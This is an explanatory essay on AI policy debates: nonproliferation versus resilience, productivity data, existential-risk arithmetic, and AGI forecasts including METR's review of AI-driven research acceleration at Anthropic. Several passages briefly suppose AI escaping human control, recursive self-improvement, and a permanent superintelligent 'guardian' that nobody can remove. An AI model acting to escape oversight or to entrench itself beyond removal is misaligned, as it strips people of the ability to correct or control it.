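They also make the political objection that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This counts against requiring developers to get a licence, but not against spending public money on better defences.

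### Drastic measures and resilience

The drastic measures at issue are mainly forms of *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. Governments could license developers, restrict exports of chips, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If AI is likely to escape human control, it makes sense to have only a few developers to watch.

If AI is a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions would make matters worse. A handful of companies would gain power that their rivals could no longer check. Many products would depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses, as Windows computers did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. Fewer independent researchers could study the most capable models, and hospitals and software developers might lose tools that help them find security flaws before attackers do. The restrictions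 would also be hard to maintain, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. Society would have few other defences once they failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor would prioritize resilience. Their proposals fall into four groups, and they expect the first three to help whatever AI turns out to be like.

| Aim | Examples | If AI proves very hard to control |
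|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Protect the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build knowledge and skills | Fund research on AI risks, hire technical experts in government, require developers to be transparent | Still useful |
| Detect and limit harm | Early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for defenders | Still useful |
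| Spread AI and its oversight widely | Open-weight models, more competition, several regulators | Could make control harder |

They cautiously recommend the last group for now and want governments to be ready to change course. Changing course would be easy enough with regulators but much harder with open-weight models, because a government cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

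The proposals have become more specific since 2025. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor called for using AI to help test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids, and for rewarding experts who find flaws in their systems. To guard against biological attacks, they want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully and governments to track dangerous materials. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Unger and Narayanan also call for more research on AI that helps workers do their jobs instead of replacing them.

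So Narayanan and Kapoor want a good deal of preparation. They accept that governments should do more than they do now, and their second and third groups overlap with the technical research and better government that Karnofsky favoured. The disagreement is mostly about licences, bans and pacing. Their essay also excludes military AI, because they think it needs separate analysis, so it does little to address the worry about a ruler with an automated army.

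### What the economy shows so far

Events since the essay appeared have tested half of its argument. AI's abilities have grown faster than most people expected, and by one measure its use has spread quickly too. Two years after its first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, compared with 20% who had adopted personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison doesn't account for how little most people used AI or how much more a computer cost.

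The effects on output have been much smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (8 December 2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.4% in a year, revised from 2.1%. That is close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year over the previous business cycle. AI cannot explain all of this improvement, because the period began about three years before ChatGPT was released.

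In the latest quarter, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked did not change. But quarterly figures are volatile, and the first estimate for this one was 3.6%, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). One good quarter can't show that AI has begun to transform the economy, though several in a row would be stronger evidence.

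Employment was also holding up in the spring of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay Narayanan and Kapoor answered that May, noted that unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Less reassuringly, the share of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A fall would be expected if machines were starting to replace workers, but the share can fall for many other reasons.

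These figures are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now. They are only weak evidence about whether the change will stay slow, because some theories of explosive growth, including MacAskill and Moorhouse's, also predict little effect at this stage.

The economist Tyler Cowen predicted in a 2026 talk that human bottlenecks would keep AI from raising economic growth by more than about half a percentage point, from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After twenty years, the economy would be roughly 10% larger than without AI. The gain would be worthwhile, and gradual enough to give governments plenty of time to adjust.

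### The critics and the later restatement

Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he finds the essay's view of safety unconvincing. He points to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and argues that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their reply that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to adopt AI. The four speed limits therefore give little protection against misuse. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability.

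Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders can usually gain more than attackers if governments invest in resilience. They cite computer security, where programs that far outpace people at finding software flaws have been freely available for years and became mainly defensive tools. But they admit that the American government has done little of what they recommend. It struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate its agencies, while an order restricting a few companies needs only the president. This weakens the practical case for relying on resilience.

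Other critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. If it will, workers can't stay employed by moving to new tasks, because AI will do those too, including supervising other AI. This seems right about the long run, since speed limits can delay the loss of jobs but can't prevent it once machines do every task better and more cheaply. The limits still matter a great deal to a government deciding what to do this year, because a thirty-year delay would give it time to retrain a generation.

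Scott Alexander challenged the essay's prediction that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. He argued that evolution did not shape human brains for forecasting contests, so it would be strange if people had already reached the limit. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends on tools, including AI, and that they are comparing AI with people who use those tools. That comparison is a reasonable measure of human power, but it doesn't show that workers will keep their jobs. If a person adds almost nothing to what the AI could do alone, an employer has little reason to pay for both.

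Alexander also put great weight on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and was surprised that the essay barely discussed it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that researchers were "nowhere close" to it and that even if it happened, it would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. They conceded in a footnote that recursive self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

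That exception has since become more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, perhaps through self-improvement. He added that he was not very worried about it. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It will measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. But an AI that cannot write a good paper alone may still make human researchers much faster, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests.

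### Does uncertainty favour carrying on?

Cowen has also made an argument that doesn't depend on slow growth. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, March 2023), he wrote that no one at the start of printing foresaw what it would lead to, and no one can foresee what AI will lead to either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely. He denied that stopping would be the safe choice, arguing that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway. A country that held back, in his view, might face the same upheaval without AI's benefits, or with China in the lead. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

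Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that uncertainty about a danger is not evidence of safety. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Not knowing what the aliens wanted would not lead anyone to conclude that everything would be fine. Listing ninety-nine harmless possibilities and giving each the same chance as an attack would not make people safer either, because the number of possibilities on a list doesn't determine how likely each one is.

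History also supports different conclusions depending on which events one compares AI with. No major invention since the start of farming has killed everyone, which makes AI look safe. But if AI is more like a new, smarter species, Alexander argued, the record is alarming, because earlier human species disappeared after smarter ones replaced them. He estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction.

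Alexander's reply shows that "it will probably be fine" does not follow from "nobody knows", but it is less effective against Cowen's point that stopping is uncertain too. Alexander also claimed that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. This has the same flaw as counting scenarios, since someone who knows nothing about a ball's colour cannot give "red", "blue" and "green" a 50% chance each. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a personal best guess may be good enough for a bet but not to justify restricting what other people can do.

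Cowen claims that nobody can predict AI's effects, but he also expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably. Some effects are also easier to predict than others. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* points out that engineers can tell a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society over a century.

Even if Cowen is right, his argument applies mainly to pausing AI. It doesn't rule out cheaper preparation, and he supported alignment research and had funded some of it. LawAI, a legal research group, starts from the same uncertainty but argues that if transformative AI may arrive within ten years and nobody knows what it will be able to do, governments should keep as many options open as they can. In its view, they should start building the capacity to respond now, because a government that waits until it understands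 the technology may have no one able to act on what it has learned.

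## The case for putting war, pandemics and other known dangers first

People who would put war and pandemics first argue that money and political attention are limited, and that both do more good against dangers whose size people can estimate and whose remedies they already know. On this view, a government can want to keep its options open on AI and still spend its next billion dollars on something else. The argument doesn't require believing that human-replacing AI is impossible, or even distant.

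Pandemics are the clearest example of a known danger. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19 followed in 2020. At about one every twenty years, a government can expect another within a generation without relying on a theory of the future. Nobody can estimate the rate of AI catastrophes this way, because none has happened.

The remedies for these dangers have a track record too. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, and every winter's flu tests the laboratories that watch for new diseases. Arms control is harder to judge, but inspectors can count warheads, and the United States and Russia have far fewer than they had in the 1980s. Nobody can prove that the hotline Washington and Moscow opened after the Cuban Missile Crisis has prevented a war, but it costs very little, and it is hard to see how it could make war more likely.

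The best reason to put known dangers first seems to be that it is easier to tell whether a measure against them will help, as with a vaccine that has passed its trials. With AI, it is often unclear whether a measure would help or harm, which is why Karnofsky issued only a call to vigilance. This reason holds even for someone who thinks AI is the greater threat.

### What a historical record can show

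The historical record is much better for ordinary pandemics and wars than for the worst ones. Two world wars broke out between 1914 and 1939 and none has broken out since, so estimates of their frequency depend on whether the count starts in 1900 or in 1946. No country has fought a nuclear war against an enemy that also had nuclear weapons, and there is no record of an engineered pathogen capable of killing everyone. David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) cites a study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that estimated the frequency of such biological catastrophes in three ways. The highest estimate is more than 10,000 times the lowest. People who fear these events most are relying on models and judgment, much as people who fear AI are.

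Some dangers also can't have a record in advance. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, distinguishes a *state risk*, which lasts as long as the world stays in some condition, from a *transition risk*, which people face once while the world changes. Countries with nuclear arsenals risk war every year, so each peaceful year provides a little evidence about the next. The transition to superintelligent AI will happen only once. Until then, there will be no record of disaster whether the technology is deadly or harmless, so the lack of one is very little evidence either way.

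Supporters of AI work also point to spending. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats. But it notes that investors are not spending tens of billions of dollars to create better viruses, while companies are spending at least that much to make AI more capable. This is a good reason to expect the danger from AI to change faster than its history would suggest, but much weaker support for the website's claim that an American child born today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school.

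### Pascal's mugging

A more philosophical objection concerns tiny chances of enormous outcomes. Suppose a stranger asks for the $100 in your wallet and promises to bring you a quadrillion dollars tomorrow. If you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected payoff is $1,000, so handing over the money passes the expected-value test. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise more. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*. Most people would keep the money, and some philosophers conclude that decision-makers should ignore very small probabilities or give them less weight.

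Some arguments about existential risk do resemble the mugger's promise, in that they get their force from the size of one very large number. As Thorstad recounts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, and multiplied that number by a reduction in risk of one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The result is 10⁸, so this tiny reduction would be worth as much as saving a hundred million people.

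Pascal's mugging relies on a tiny probability of enormous stakes, and a 10% chance of catastrophe isn't tiny. Doctors routinely investigate symptoms that are much less likely than that to mean cancer. At 10%, the argument also doesn't need to count 10¹⁶ descendants, because the eight billion people now alive are enough.

However, the 10% in these debates is often the chance that the technology *arrives*. The chance that a particular programme prevents a disaster is much smaller, perhaps one in a million for a government and far less for a single donor. A donor who gives to nuclear disarmament also has a tiny chance of preventing a disaster. Anyone who refuses to act on such small chances should therefore stop trying to prevent nuclear war too, and spend the money on malaria nets instead.

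Narayanan and Kapoor complain that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are badly founded, which can be true even of a large probability. Unlike the Pascal's mugging objection, this one would apply even if the stakes were modest. It is a reason to check how the forecasters reached 10%, but it doesn't justify treating the figure as if it were one in a trillion.

### What a safer century is worth

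Thorstad accepts expected value and counts future people as fully as living ones. He objects to the arithmetic.

In *High risk, low reward* he starts with a simple model. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity probably won't last long, so the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries.

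Suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth and leave later risks unchanged. If the risk was 20% a century, it falls to 18% for this one, which raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, counting this one and the four expected after it, so the cut is worth 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. If the risk was only 2% a century, the cut raises the chance of survival by 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the cut is again worth a tenth of a century. The two effects always cancel, so a higher risk doesn't make the work more valuable. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century.

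This is a problem for campaigners who argue that the work matters so much because the risk is so high, which Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes as a common assumption. The problem is greater if later centuries are worth more than this one. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as this century when the risk is 20%, but 49,950 times as much when it is 0.2%.

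Thorstad thinks the best way to rescue the campaigners' argument is to suppose that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, which he calls the *time of perils* hypothesis. The table shows how this hypothesis changes the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
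|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Reducing a danger is very valuable only if the danger will end soon and almost completely. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die, so it makes more sense to spend the money on enjoying the time left.

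He then examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds them all inconclusive. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how that would make it thousands of times safer. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but they may also keep inventing dangerous technologies. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

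Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, saying in a footnote that the question is too large for one paper. For this subject, that is the most important gap in his argument. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might suppress the other dangers. The paper gives a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and acknowledges that this is a subjective judgment. Giving the most favourable case in the table a 10% chance makes the cut in risk worth at least 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model.

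The reply's arithmetic works, but the answer now depends almost entirely on a guess. An all-powerful guardian that nobody can remove is also close to the lock-in that worried Karnofsky. A defender who lowers the probability from 10% to one in a billion, then compensates by assuming a larger future, is again relying on a tiny chance of a huge payoff, as in Pascal's mugging. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) starts with a possible 10⁵² happy people, a number so large that it can outweigh almost any doubt.

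### Three steps in the usual calculation

*Three mistakes* disputes particular steps in calculations such as Bostrom's, including multiplying all possible future lives by a small change in risk. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting the billion years in Bostrom's calculation, the risk per century would have to average about two in a million. People today might lower the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the risk a million centuries from now. The usual reply is again that the time of perils will end, so that surviving this century secures the rest.

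Another mistake is to treat one danger as the only one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. Under their most favourable model, it would cost no more than $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad points out that people saved from a pathogen could still die in some other catastrophe. If the total risk is 20% per century and the programme lowers only this century's biological risk, the cost rises to $250–1,000 per year of life saved, more than the roughly $100 that good global health programmes need. His correction therefore weakens the long-term case for preventing pandemics as well as the case for AI work.

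The last mistake concerns the size of the future population. William MacAskill has imagined 50 quadrillion future people. Demographers expect the population to peak this century and then shrink, and one projection that Thorstad cites leaves only twenty to thirty billion people still to be born. If so, extinction would destroy much less than MacAskill supposed. A war or famine that kills many people but not everyone could matter between a tenth and a hundredth as much as extinction, because it would also reduce the number of people born later. This is Thorstad's most direct support for putting war first. But it assumes that present fertility trends will continue for many centuries, and he acknowledges that digital minds, if they count, could multiply far faster than people.

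*High risk, low reward* accepts that none of this affects measures whose benefits to people alive today justify their cost. A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that eight billion people die saves 8,000 of them on average, however few descendants they have. Thorstad's models also leave out disasters that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship. His argument is strong against the claim that AI work must outrank everything else because the future is so large, but it doesn't show that pandemics or war should outrank AI.

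### Does worrying about AI crowd out other worries?

Critics have long complained that fear of future AI draws attention away from the harm AI does now. In 2016, Baum quoted the researcher Kate Crawford, who called superintelligence a distraction from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that made the same complaint and told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

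In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021), Scott Alexander questioned whether worrying about future AI risks distracts from present ones. He noted that people seldom argue this way about other dangers. Hardly anyone says that we should worry about today's smaller wars instead of nuclear war, or that pandemic preparedness distracts from ordinary pneumonia. Borrowing from economics, he suggested that two worries can be *substitutes*, where more of one means less of the other, or *complements*, where each increases interest in the other. Concern about police violence and concern about police faking evidence are probably complements, because both make people more suspicious of the police. He saw no reason why present and future AI risks should be a rare pair of substitutes.

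His argument relies on how odd the comparisons sound, which is weak evidence. Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks. If the extinction warnings were a distraction, people who read them should have been less concerned about present harms than the control group.

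Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this. In the first experiment, the warnings slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause present harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fits the distraction claim. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Every group in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

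The experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, and a legislature with limited time might respond differently. Narayanan once made the distraction argument himself, but *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him admitting that he "was wrong about the distraction argument". He thinks groups campaigning on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

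Warnings of extinction may also be too unpersuasive to draw much attention away from other dangers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

Money is different from attention because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. Alexander pointed out that much of the money for long-term AI work came from people who wanted to prevent existential catastrophes. If they lost interest in AI, they would probably turn to nuclear war or pandemics rather than biased algorithms. So long-term AI work takes little money from efforts against AI's present harms, but it may well take money from efforts against war, pandemics and other known dangers.

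### Measures that serve more than one purpose

Baum thought the choice between present and future AI problems was partly unnecessary because some measures would help with both. Besides research on harmful side effects, he proposed that AI researchers judge their work by its benefit to society, instead of pursuing greater capability for its own sake, and that governments build closer links with the people who develop AI. He thought those links were weak because computer scientists had little tradition of working on policy, many distrusted regulation, and private companies paid far more than governments. An official who understands how these systems fail can write better rules for self-driving cars now and for more powerful machines later.

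The same reasoning applies to some dangers outside AI. Screening synthetic DNA orders, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would make it harder to build a pathogen with or without help from AI. A hotline between Washington and Beijing could carry a warning about an out-of-control AI system as easily as one about a missile. Governments can justify such measures without first deciding which danger is greatest.

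The overlap has limits, though. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* warns that some fixes for present systems won't work on much more capable ones. A vaccine factory wouldn't prevent a coup by an automated army, and research on controlling AI won't stop a natural strain of flu. When spending helps against only one danger, a government still has to compare the risks and what its money would achieve against each.

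## How soon such AI may arrive and how far the forecasts can be trusted

Published forecasts of when AI could replace human workers range from next year to the next century. They differ partly because forecasters are predicting different things, and partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving and whether it will soon do most of the work of improving itself.

### The main forecasts

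For more than a decade, researchers have asked experts when human-replacing AI may arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported one of the early polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues wrote up. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that a survey by the website AI Digest drew forecasters already inclined to expect fast progress.

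The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also questions *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The newest forecast in the table comes from a team of six at the AI Futures Project.

| Who made the forecast | When | What the AI must be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
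| Experts polled by Müller and Bostrom | Published 2016 | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | Even chance around 2040–2050 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2116 |
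| AI Digest's forecasters | 2025 survey | Every cognitive task, better than people | Median 2030 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional and at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters questioned with the panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
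| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Replace a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel's dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the experts gave a one in five chance that this won't happen. On that assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the forecasts by the 80% chance of agreement gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with an even chance in the late 2050s. A government planning twenty years ahead would face about a one in three chance of AGI within that time.

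The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how much AI will matter by 2040. On average, they gave a 24% chance that it will rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. These add up to a 35% chance of something like transformative AI, well above the 20% chance of AGI by about the same date. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. Still, the gap fits Karnofsky's view that AI could transform society without first replacing most workers.

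The AI Futures Project team thinks white-collar AI could arrive about two decades before the panel's median date, even though the team uses a stricter definition, which requires the AI to beat *top* experts at virtually every task rather than the 90th percentile. Timing explains some of the difference, because the panel answered six months before the report that did most to change the team's minds. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), prediction markets and models that project trends in computing power give dates in between, now centred on the 2030s.

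Two expert surveys taken years apart gave similar dates, which doesn't quite fit the joke critics sometimes make that human-level AI is always a few decades away. Müller and Bostrom's experts named the 2040s when that decade was about 30 years away, and the 2026 panel named a similar date for a much more demanding kind of AI.

### Why two wordings gave dates 69 years apart

AI Impacts notes that its questions about tasks and occupations always get very different answers, so the gap between 2047 and 2116 is not peculiar to one survey. In its 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

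One likely cause is that some respondents were estimating when machines would be adopted. AI Impacts defines full automation as requiring only that machines "could be built" to do each job better and more cheaply. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment as well. If specialists reviewing the field read the question that way, some busy respondents probably did too.

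The other likely cause is that people had to picture particular jobs before they answered the occupation question. "Every task" is abstract, so respondents may agree that machines will do every task without thinking of specific ones, such as setting a child's broken arm.

Analysing the survey answers adds more uncertainty. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and others for the probability by a given year. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves, and that both steps call for judgment. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance within ten years, 10% within twenty and 25% within forty. The year for a 50% chance lies beyond all three answers, so it depends on the curve the analyst chose. A date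 as remote as 2116 is especially sensitive to that choice.

The early part of the forecast matters more than the midpoint when deciding whether to prepare, and the answers to the two wordings of the question differ much less there. The researchers gave a 10% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 10% chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2037. A minister who prepares for one-in-ten risks would have to start planning within about a decade on either wording.

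### What METR found at Anthropic

One investigation changed the shortest forecasts in November 2026. METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that METR took no payment for this.

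METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered it to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the lower number may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

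The evidence that progress is accelerating also depends partly on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in ability, after which progress continued at the old rate. That reading is much harder to sustain once Anthropic's internal models are included. Outsiders had not expected this acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt as having predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

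A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible, because a company can also progress faster by buying more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

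Readers cannot check much of the evidence for this finding. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question. The finding deserves more trust than a company's account of itself, but less than a result other researchers can reproduce.

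### How much faster researchers must be working

A doubling in overall progress would mean that AI is making the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates the size of this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

AI improves because developers use more computing power in training and find better algorithms. Help from AI speeds up only the search for better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since half of one plus half of three is two. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

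Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance does not supply more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that it takes ten times as much in total, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

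That agreement offers limited reassurance, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the calculation is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If the speed-up is 1.3, which would not surprise METR, and computing power and algorithms contribute equally, algorithms need to improve only 1.6 times as fast. Squaring that gives a productivity multiplier of about 2.6 for researchers. An AI with that effect would be a very good tool, but much further from replacing researchers than one that made them ten times as productive.

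Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which Cotra thinks the company has already crossed. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes *or expects* overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, as Cotra notes, the company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already passed the company's early-warning level.

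### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

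Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, later gave a different impression. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November. He may have been using the term loosely for any help AI gives its developers, or the lab's experience may have changed in the weeks between.

Both companies' results could be accurate, since one company may have made better use of AI than another. That would also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers. But the rate at a single company would then be a poor guide to the whole industry, at least until its competitors catch up.

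### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of progress going that fast by November. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After the report, all of them thought one was likely to arrive in 2027.

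They used the new evidence to estimate a date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing what to investigate, pointed to July or September 2027. Extending a chart of the share of Anthropic's research automated by AI gave late 2027, and extending staff members' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median date was February 2027.

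The four methods agree to within about a year and a half, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all the data come from Anthropic. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, or staff have overestimated their productivity, several of the dates would move later together. The model also gave the observation a less than 4% chance. The model may be wrong, as the team concluded, but the observation may be wrong too, since it is an estimate with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

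In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He finds it only moderate evidence for an *intelligence explosion*, in which progress then keeps accelerating until AI is superintelligent.

An explosion requires a loop in which better AI does more research, the extra research produces still better AI, and each round of improvement is at least as large as the last. Davidson accepts that recent gains in ability have produced a surprising amount of extra research labour. It remains uncertain whether that labour will keep producing gains if the number of chips available for experiments grows no faster than before. A doubling of the pace without a bottleneck in chips counts against economists who expected one almost immediately, but the bottleneck could come later. Even without the loop, Davidson expects full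 automation to make AI progress two or three times as fast, which he thinks the world could not handle.

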